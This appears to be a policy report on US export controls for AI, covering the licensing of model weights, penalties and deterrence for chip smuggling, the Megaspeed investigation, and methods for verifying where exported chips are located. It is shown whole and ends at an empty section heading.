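None of the main AI bills before Congress in late November 2026 appears to require a license to export model weights. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licenses, and the FRONTIER Act would set federal safety standards for powerful models (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act concerns remote use of controlled equipment. Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicize the risks of Chinese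 ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

No foreign government seems to license weights by name either. China comes closest. Since 2020 it has restricted exports of some AI technology, including algorithms that recommend content based on users' data, which gave the Chinese government a say in the sale of TikTok. Yet Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models without apparent objection from the government.

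### Why a file is harder to control than a chip

Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number. The file is about 1 terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, sending it takes

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

To smuggle 1,000 H100s, someone has to move about 125 servers weighing about 16 metric tons, and needs a supplier, a carrier and a data center. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly staged thousands of replicas because an auditor could notice missing servers. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so an auditor wouldn't find anything missing. Customs can't recognize the transfer either, because an encrypted copy of the weights looks like any other encrypted data.

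Copying also changes how a black market would work. A smuggled server can have only one owner at a time, and its price stays high while servers are scarce. Anyone who buys a stolen model can sell more copies at almost no cost, so competition would push the price towards zero unless the few people who had the file kept it to themselves. Officials therefore couldn't rely on a lasting black-market premium to judge whether their controls were working.

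Whoever gets the file still needs chips to run it. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, barely enough to hold a terabyte of weights and the data the model is working on. Two such servers would leave more room, and at the prices Reuters reported in October 2026, they would cost about $1.8 million in China. An intelligence agency could easily afford that, but serving millions of customers would take thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a thief uses a stolen model, but they can't stop the thief from using it.

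### Transfers, theft and publication

Model weights can reach another country if their developer sends them, if somebody steals them, or if the developer publishes them. A license can directly control only the developer's own transfers.

A developer that wants to serve European customers quickly may put a copy of its model in a data center in Ireland. It might also sell a copy to a foreign bank or ministry that wants to run the model on its own servers. These transfers involve contracts, engineers and a company with assets in the United States, so officials can require the company to apply for a license beforehand, punish it if it doesn't, and require it to secure the copy.

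A recipient might protect the weights less well than their developer does. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers whom it approved case by case, much as a licensing office would. Within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to take down copies, but it couldn't retrieve those people had already downloaded.

Licensing can help prevent the theft of model weights only by making developers protect them better, since thieves don't apply for licenses and stealing trade secrets is already a crime. In 2024, researchers at the think tank RAND described 38 ways to attack a developer's systems, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also proposed five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most operations by the most capable states.

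One defense is to slow transfers out of the computers that hold the weights. A model's answers are short texts, so these computers rarely need to send out a terabyte. If a developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, copying the file takes more than nine days instead of 13 minutes, which gives its staff time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. They don't stop an employee who can walk out with a drive, so a developer also has to restrict physical access to the machines.

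A license requirement could in principle also cover publication, if developers had to apply before posting the weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Entry 4E091 did not require a license for publication. The United States had tried once before to license the publication of software, which led to litigation.

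### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States treated most encryption software as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export. Companies could fairly easily export programs with keys of up to 40 bits, but stronger ones usually needed an individual license. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers, so foreign customers had good reason to want stronger encryption.

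Stronger software spread abroad anyway. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. Because printed books didn't need a license, PGP's supporters also published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Nobody could do this with a large model, because a trillion weights, at two characters each and 5,000 characters per page, would fill 400 million pages.

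Two academics challenged the export controls on encryption under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, was a graduate student when the State Department told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favor, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that officials had too much discretion over what programmers could publish. The judges also objected that the rules set no firm deadline for a final decision and didn't let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

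Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court recognized that national security could justify some limits, and it sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules without striking down the export controls.

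By then the government had granted most of what the two men wanted. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength to most customers after a technical review. It also let people post source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits had added pressure, and so had American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption as well, and a majority of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

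The encryption precedent is weaker for the best closed models. A few skilled programmers could write a good encryption program from published research, but a company needs thousands of chips to train a leading model. Foreign developers therefore can't replace an American model as easily as they replaced American encryption.

It is also uncertain whether model weights would receive the same legal protection as source code. The court in Junger's case stressed that programmers can read source code and learn from it, but a trillion numbers mean almost nothing to a human reader. A court might therefore say that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay. On the other hand, researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, which looks more like an exchange of ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled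 but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Under the reasoning in Bernstein's case, such a system would need clear criteria, a firm deadline and a right to go to court. BIS's ordinary procedure offers little of this, and its 90-day limit is flexible.

### Open-weight models

A foreign company that can't get an American closed model can download an open-weight one, so controls on closed weights deny it roughly the lead that closed models have over open ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In late 2024, it had estimated a lag of about a year, using a somewhat different method.

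If free models lag closed ones by three months, BIS's average processing time of 62 days would take up about two-thirds of that lag. A foreign customer could wait two months for permission to buy a closed model that a free one would match a month later.

The average lag may make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can tune a model for the tests used in these comparisons, and a model that does well on them may be less reliable at long or unusual tasks. The lag also varies by field, and in autumn 2026 the leading closed models still did clearly better on broad comparisons. For a dangerous ability such as finding unknown software flaws, a lag of even a few months could be valuable because it would give companies time to repair their systems.

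The United States can't cut off this substitute on its own. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and people in other countries have copies. If BIS required American developers to apply for a license before publishing, foreign users would probably turn to Chinese models, and American companies would lose influence over the tools that others build on.

### Copying a model through its answers

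A company can also learn from a closed model without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects its answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller ones that cost less to run. Most American laboratories forbid competitors from distilling their models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models. Both laboratories compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records. The numbers also don't show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

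The amount of data involved is small. If each exchange contains 4 kilobytes of text, or roughly 700 words, 16 million exchanges come to

16,000,000 × 4 kilobytes = 64 gigabytes,

about a sixteenth of the size of the trillion-weight file. A copy of the weights reproduces everything the model can do, however, while a distilled model learns only what its questions happened to draw out. Its developer also needs a decent model to begin with and enough chips to train it.

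Entry 4E091 wouldn't have stopped this, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. A license for access, like the one Commerce demanded in June 2026, could legally cover it. But Anthropic already barred Chinese companies from using its models, and it says the accused developers got around the ban through false accounts and resellers. A licensing office would have to find the same false accounts, and would probably depend on the laboratories to do so, as Britain's exchange control depended on banks.

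### The case for licensing weights anyway

Few companies hold weights that a control like 4E091 would cover. BIS could assign several officers to each leading AI developer, whereas India's import officials had to judge thousands of factories they knew little about. These developers have offices and valuable assets in the United States, so they can't ignore a penalty as easily as a dealer in Shenzhen can. Licensing would also give the government a record of where developers keep copies of their weights abroad.

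A legal duty could also make developers spend more on security, because a developer doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. Suppose a stolen model would cost its developer $1 billion in lost business and cost everyone else another $4 billion. A security measure costs $100 million and reduces the chance of theft by 5 percentage points:

Benefit to the developer: 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

Benefit to everyone, including the developer: 0.05 × $5 billion = $250 million

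The developer wouldn't choose to pay for the measure, even though it is worth two and a half times its cost. BIS could make it a condition of a license, as the 2025 rule did for weights stored abroad.

A security condition on an export license protects only the weights that a company wants to send abroad. Spies can also steal weights from a data center in the United States, and a developer that never exports its weights needs no export license. Congress could require developers to meet certain security standards wherever they keep the weights. Regulators would then use export licensing mainly to decide which foreign companies and governments may receive a copy.

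If BIS wanted to try again, it could start with a narrow published control. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS first identify the technical features that make a model worrying and then use a category it keeps for newly controlled items. Developers would know the criteria in advance, whereas Anthropic did not in June 2026. But BIS would have to revise the criteria often as models improved, and drop a model from the control once an equally capable one was free to download.

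## Do the penalties for unlicensed chip exports deter?

Anyone who sends AI chips to China without a license risks prison, a fine of twice the shipment's value and a ban on further exports. If the authorities punished the smugglers behind one shipment in four, these penalties would make most chip smuggling unprofitable. The actual share is probably far lower, and some of the people who organize the trade are beyond the reach of American courts.

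### What the law allows

Willfully breaking the export rules is a crime under the Export Control Reform Act. Each violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and a court can also confiscate the goods and the proceeds. The Justice Department prosecutes these cases.

BIS can impose civil penalties itself, without proving that anyone meant to break the law. The maximum for each violation is twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The act set the fixed sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by 2025. The fixed sum hardly matters for AI chips, because twice the value of a single server can exceed it.

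BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which bars it from any deal in goods covered by the regulations. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last ten years. BIS can add a foreign company that ignores American fines to the Entity List, and it doesn't have to prove a past violation to do so.

### The prosecutions since 2025

The table lists the main criminal cases over AI chips, with details from Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, Gerut, and Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The last column gives the time from the first alleged offense to the charge.

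| Case and date of charge | Main charge | Value | Reported outcome | Time to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California (August 2025) | Exporting chips without a license | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments | Charges against two people | 34 months |
| Janford Realtor, Florida (November 2025) | Conspiracy to export chips illegally | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | Charges against four people; prosecutors seek to confiscate 50 H200s | 26 months |
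| Operation Gatekeeper (October to December 2025) | Smuggling and conspiracy | At least $160 million of chips, including failed attempts | One man has pleaded guilty | 2 to 3 years |
| English, Kelly and Zheng (March 2026) | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | $170 million order, which failed | Charges against three people | 34 months |
| Supermicro (March 2026) | Conspiracy to violate export controls | At least $510 million of servers | One guilty plea; one trial due in March 2027 | 2 to 3 years |
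| California man (around October 2026) | Smuggling chips to China | More than $300 million | Arrest | Not reported |

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. These are probably the six in the table, which lists 16 people. The 17th defendant would be a company belonging to the man who pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper.

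The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025. According to prosecutors, the smugglers used straw buyers, who told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. The chips went to American warehouses, where workers replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand. The shipping papers listed them as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". The man who pleaded guilty had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

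Export rules do little to stop someone from buying the chips inside the United States, as Jack Burnham points out in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. He wants Congress to make sellers check their American customers more carefully.

On the day of the Gatekeeper announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) complained that he had done so hours after the Justice Department warned of grave risks from smuggling the same chips. Smugglers still needed a license and didn't have one, so the decision gave them no legal defense. But it may have led some to expect milder treatment.

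Prosecutors generally took two to three years to bring charges. By then, a chip with a useful life of four years would be more than halfway through it. The table makes investigators look somewhat slower than they were, because they can't start until something arouses suspicion. In the Florida case, the alleged smuggling continued until the month of the indictment. But the table leaves out open investigations, which may take the longest. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, expects cases now under investigation won't lead to charges for several years.

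### Settlements with large companies

BIS has collected much larger sums from well-known companies:

| Company | Settlement | Conduct | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | Sent $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea | About $252 million |
| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | Supplied chip design tools to a Chinese military university | $140 million, including criminal penalties |
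| Bosch | June 2026 | Supplied sensors and software to Huawei | About $36 million |

None of these settlements concerned AI chips, so they are only indirect evidence of how BIS would treat a company that sold such chips illegally. They also took a long time; Cadence settled ten years after its illegal sales began in 2015.

Applied Materials paid the legal maximum of twice the transaction value. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in the agency's history. The highest was $300 million, which the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. Seagate's penalty was 27 percent of the value of the sales, well below the 200 percent maximum.

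These companies differ somewhat from a smuggler who weighs profit against risk. BIS found that Applied Materials' compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test to equipment assembled in South Korea, and that Bosch's small team lacked the expertise to handle a complicated new rule. For such companies, a large fine is mainly a reason to hire better compliance staff. Bosch also reported itself, which helped persuade the Justice Department not to prosecute.

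In its November statement, the government claimed an eighteen-fold increase in penalties over the Biden administration. That can't refer to total penalties. The Seagate penalty, imposed under Biden, was $300 million, and eighteen times that alone is $5.4 billion. By Gerut's count, BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026.

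### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, is a useful test of how fast the government acts, because officials became suspicious early:

- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation after its own monitoring turns up suspicious activity.
- September 2024: A BIS official visits Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and finds Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Officials suspect that some chips have already gone to China but have no proof. This comes from *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic article that relays New York Times reporting.
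- May 2025: Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive. The Justice Department then takes over the criminal investigation.
- October 2025: Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025) publishes a letter in which he raises the case with Commerce Secretary Lutnick.
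- November 2026: The two departments publish their account of the investigation, without announcing charges. A week later BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List.

Seventeen months passed between the inspection in June 2025 and the listing. Nvidia's own ban may not have stopped shipments in the meantime. According to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times found that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the ban. Nvidia has argued that Commerce gave it permission.

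Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on November 15, 2026, that his department had delayed action despite repeated warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but Commerce had not (Hindustan Times, *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China's access*). Cantwell also cited reports that Commerce suspended its own civil investigation in 2025 after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the investigators. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* adds that the Justice Department had asked for the case and that nobody imposed an export ban in the meantime.

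Prosecutors sometimes have a good reason to ask other agencies to delay a public listing, since it warns suspects, who may then destroy records or move the chips. But Megaspeed knew it was under suspicion once agents came to its offices in June 2025, and newspapers had reported the investigation by October. After that, secrecy was a weak reason to delay listing the company.

BIS didn't need more proof of a crime either. Its notice cites a "significant risk" that the companies were or might become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't state that any diversion occurred. Officials could probably have reached the same conclusion a year earlier. The drawback of such a low standard of proof is that Megaspeed now needs a license for everything covered by the export regulations, with a presumption of denial,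 even though it says its business is lawful and nobody has charged it.

The delay was part of a wider pause in Entity List additions. Warren wrote in July 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. She also cited a report that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. The pause began around the time of the trade truce with China, which may partly explain it.

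Chris McGuire, who had criticized the H200 approvals, doubted the listing would have much effect. BIS had left out a designation that extends an Entity List restriction to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that the worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips. The omission therefore matters mostly for slower chips.

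### What a smuggler stands to lose

The earlier calculation about fines for false invoices follows the standard theory of deterrence, which Gary Becker, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh expected gains against expected losses, as they would in any other business. If the chance of punishment is p, an offense pays on average when

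(1 − p) × gain if it succeeds > p × loss if it fails.

The government can deter unlicensed chip exports by raising the chance of punishment or the size of the penalty. Catching more offenders takes more agents and courts, while a bigger fine costs the government almost nothing. By Becker's reasoning, heavy fines are therefore better than extra policing, if offenders can pay them.

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $100 million and can resell them in China for $150 million, a premium of 50 percent. If the authorities catch the smuggler, the chips are lost and BIS imposes the maximum fine of $200 million:

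Gain if it succeeds: $150 million − $100 million = $50 million

Loss if it fails: $100 million + $200 million = $300 million

Break-even chance: 50 ÷ (50 + 300) = about 14%

At a resale price of $200 million, the gain is $100 million, and the break-even chance of punishment rises to 25 percent (100 ÷ 400). Prices in China have climbed since late 2025. If the same chips sold for $300 million, smuggling would be profitable until the chance of punishment reached 40 percent.

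Epoch AI guessed that about 25 percent of chip smuggling comes to light, including cases known only from newspapers. That rate would be nearly enough to deter smugglers in this example if every detected shipment led to a full penalty, but smuggling is much easier to detect than to punish. If half of the detected shipments led to a full penalty, the chance of receiving one would be 12.5 percent, too low to deter anyone in the example.

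The calculation also assumes that the smuggler loses the chips and can pay the fine. The break-even chance changes a good deal if either assumption is wrong:

| What happens to a smuggler who is caught | Break-even chance if the chips resell for $150 million | Break-even chance if they resell for $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the chips and pays $200 million | 14% | 25% |
| Has already sold the chips, keeps the proceeds and pays $200 million | 25% | 50% |
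| Loses the chips, but has only $5 million to pay the fine | 32% | 49% |
| Has only $5 million, and the Chinese buyer bears the loss of the chips | 91% | 95% |

The last row describes a front company that orders chips with a customer's money. Its owners risk little of their own, so a larger fine wouldn't deter them. Prosecutors found payments from China in the ALX, Janford and Gatekeeper cases, which suggests that buyers supply some of the money, though not necessarily before delivery.

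A broker in China may face no penalty, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. American officials can charge the broker and seize any assets that pass through American banks, but they may never bring the broker to trial.

Deterrence depends more on the risk smugglers perceive than on the actual risk. In the case against English, Kelly and Zheng, according to court records, Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a sales pitch because it would attract the government's attention. When Kelly replied that other people had already seen those details, Zheng allegedly wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". If the messages are genuine, the men knew about the controls but thought prosecutors couldn't prove anything.

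### Prison and the risk to large firms

Prison can deter people who can't afford to pay a fine. Suppose an organizer would earn $3 million from a shipment but has a 10 percent chance of spending five years in prison instead. The expected gain is 0.9 × $3 million = $2.7 million, so the shipment is worth the risk only to someone who would accept five years in prison for $27 million (0.1 × $27 million = $2.7 million). Many people would refuse. If the chance of prison is only 2 percent, the shipment is worth the risk to anyone who would accept five years for $147 million, which more people might do.

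Criminologists have found much the same for other crimes. Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concludes that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more reliably than the length of the sentence. Most of that research concerns street crime, and people who plan a shipment for months may pay more attention to the penalties. But a maximum of 20 years is already severe, so the government probably has more to gain by catching more smugglers than by lengthening sentences.

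A large company has far more to lose than a front company. Suppose a server maker that earns $1 billion a year abroad sells the $100 million of chips in the first example, and that if it is caught, BIS also suspends its export privileges, costing it a year's foreign profit. Its total loss is then $1.3 billion, so the sale loses money on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 50 ÷ 1,350, or about 4 percent. Supermicro has received two subpoenas from the Securities and Exchange Commission even though prosecutors have not charged it.

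The penalties may be most useful for giving legitimate companies good reason to turn away suspicious customers, as one supplier did with the $170 million order. Smugglers usually need to buy from such a company at some point. But an employee may still arrange a sale that puts the company at risk, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

### Money and staff for enforcement

The federal government spent $122 million on policing export controls in 2025, according to CyberScoop. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 480,000 H100s into China that year. At roughly $23,000 per H100, the price implied by the Financial Times's figures, they would have been worth about $11 billion. Enforcement spending was about 1 percent of that amount, and it had to cover every other controlled export too.

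Congress has since increased BIS's funding by $44 million, or 23 percent, for fiscal 2026, which implies that the agency's total budget rose from about $191 million to $235 million. BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers, and it plans posts in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Miller & Chevalier says the request would more than double the enforcement team and add specialized engineers.

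More agents could help BIS catch more smugglers, though new agents need time to learn the work and cases take years. They would have made less difference to Megaspeed's listing, because the delay came after BIS had visited the company and collected sales records, while senior officials disagreed about what to do.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Investigators could also learn about more smuggling by paying for tips. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would protect people who report export violations from retaliation and give them 10 to 30 percent of any resulting fines that BIS collects. The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid rewards in the same percentage range for tips about financial fraud since 2012.

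Rewards for informers make it expensive for smugglers to buy silence. Suppose ten people know about the $100 million shipment, including drivers, accountants and warehouse staff. If BIS collected a $200 million fine, a single informer could receive at least $20 million. Offering all ten that much to stay quiet would cost at least $200 million, and the smuggler expects to make only $50 million.

The scheme would work less well against front companies. If BIS can collect only $5 million, a 10 percent reward is $500,000, and if it collects nothing, the informant gets nothing. Congress could solve this by paying some rewards out of fines on other companies. Ten percent of the Applied Materials penalty would be about $25 million.

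BIS would also need staff to read the tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Competitors might send false reports about each other, and a witness in China could be in danger for helping American investigators. But someone inside a scheme could tell investigators things that are hard to learn from invoices, such as whether the servers in a warehouse are real.

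## Can anyone tell where a chip is after it has been exported?

American officials usually know where an exported chip was supposed to go, but they often can't tell where it is now. According to the 2024 paper *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, there was no way at the time to know a chip's location or owner after export. Nvidia has since released software that can report where its chips are running, and Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on chips sent abroad. For now, officials rely mostly on documents and visits.

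### Documents and serial numbers

When servers are exported, the exporter files the details electronically with the US government, the carrier lists the goods and the parties involved, and the receiving warehouse records what arrived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests tracing the serial numbers of a random sample of chips through all these records.

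Chips get harder to track with each resale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them and others to server makers or a few large distributors. The distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips, although it can't ignore warning signs.

BIS's records of license applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it still has. BIS generally doesn't require chip owners to keep inventory logs, but foreign data centers that it has approved in advance must keep them and report twice a year.

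Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as the least effective way to locate a chip, because smugglers can forge papers or hide behind other companies.

### Visits by officials and manufacturers

BIS also conducts end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to confirm that an item is where the license or sale documents said it would be and that the buyer is using it as promised. BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024. In 2023, one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

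BIS completed a record of more than 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, with help from other embassy staff and agents who traveled from the United States. But the checks covered every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. BIS processed about 25 license applications that year for every check it made, and some checks were on goods that hadn't needed a license.

American officers can't arrive unannounced in China. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges each visit and sends its own staff along. The ministry has sometimes delayed or blocked visits for long periods. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the stricter Entity List. China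 then allowed more visits, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

These conditions matter mainly for licensed sales, such as H200 sales. A buyer of smuggled chips in Shenzhen doesn't appear in BIS's records, so officers wouldn't know to ask for a visit.

Nvidia inspects some customers' sites too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But by Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia had found about 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed imported. Unless Nvidia has since located the rest, its count shows only how many chips were at the sites it inspected.

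### How inspectors get fooled

The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who counted boxes and read stickers would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald report, citing the indictment, that one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Inspectors can make this harder by checking in advance who will meet them and by turning on some of the servers. Each of Nvidia's recent data-center chips also contains a unique secret key. A working chip can use its key to prove its identity, which a copied sticker can't do.

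Video inspections cost less than in-person visits, but a company could show old or computer-generated footage. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that the inspector direct the camera live and ask staff to do unexpected things, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Another proposed method requires no visits. BIS would pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would check that they were genuine. An owner whose chips were already in China would struggle to get them back in time.

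Suppose a data center has secretly sent 10 percent of its chips to China, and BIS asks for 20 of those it is supposed to have. The chance that at least one of the 20 is missing is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, the chance falls to 18 percent. Random requests are therefore good at exposing large-scale diversion, like the alleged Supermicro scheme, but can easily miss a few stolen servers. BIS would also need a register of who owns which chip, and it doesn't have one.

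### Timing a chip's answer

A chip can help to show where it is by answering a question quickly. The test has three steps:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the answer took.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old answer and replay it. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers a millisecond, and has to go there and back:

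Maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server.

A landmark server in Singapore would be about 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest part of China, so a round trip over fiber between them would take at least 20 milliseconds. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, responds in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in China.

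A slow answer proves much less than a fast one. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be in Shanghai, or in Johor on a busy network. A chip that doesn't answer may be broken, switched off, in a crate or in a Chinese data center that blocks the test. Smugglers wouldn't normally let a chip answer a server near its real location, so officials would mostly learn which chips had passed and which needed a closer look.

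Some chips will stop responding simply because they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 2,000 stopped responding, BIS would have good reason to send someone to inspect the data center.

The test is less useful near a border. Every millisecond the chip spends preparing its answer adds 100 kilometers to the maximum distance. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so even with a landmark server in the same city, a chip there would have to answer in less than 1.4 milliseconds for the test to rule out China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining the times from several servers and getting information about the network from internet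 providers.

A smuggler can easily delay a chip's answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Signals travel faster through air than through fiber, at nearly 300,000 kilometers a second, so a chip with a direct radio link could be up to 1,500 kilometers from a landmark server and still answer in 10 milliseconds. Anyone who controlled a landmark server could falsify the times it recorded, and anyone who copied a chip's key could have another device answer in its place.

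*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this kind of tracking as highly feasible but fairly imprecise, and expected it to take two to four years. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald thought it could be ready in about one. They report that a rudimentary version has already worked on H100s.

### Who would run the test?

Avellar and Grunewald expect chip companies to write the software and set up the landmark servers, and BIS to periodically ask exporters or chip owners to run the test. They estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the network covered 1 million chips, the high estimate for the servers would come to $12.50 per chip per year, compared with a price of around $30,000 per chip.

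Nvidia would then be checking its own customers, and it would lose sales if it found a problem. BIS could run the servers itself or have independent auditors do it, but foreign companies might be even more reluctant to connect their data centers to a system run by the US government.

Nvidia already has a product that does some of this. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software for data centers to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. It is now called Fleet Intelligence and is free. The software can also check a chip's identity using the chip's built-in key, but only on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor an H100 or H200 but can't check its identity.

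On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies are a sensible target because a smuggler can use a real cloud business as cover, and Megaspeed was a cloud company.

The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, while Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia hasn't disclosed what it will do to companies that refuse to install it. Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips, but a company that has already received its order may not care.

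### Objections to tracking

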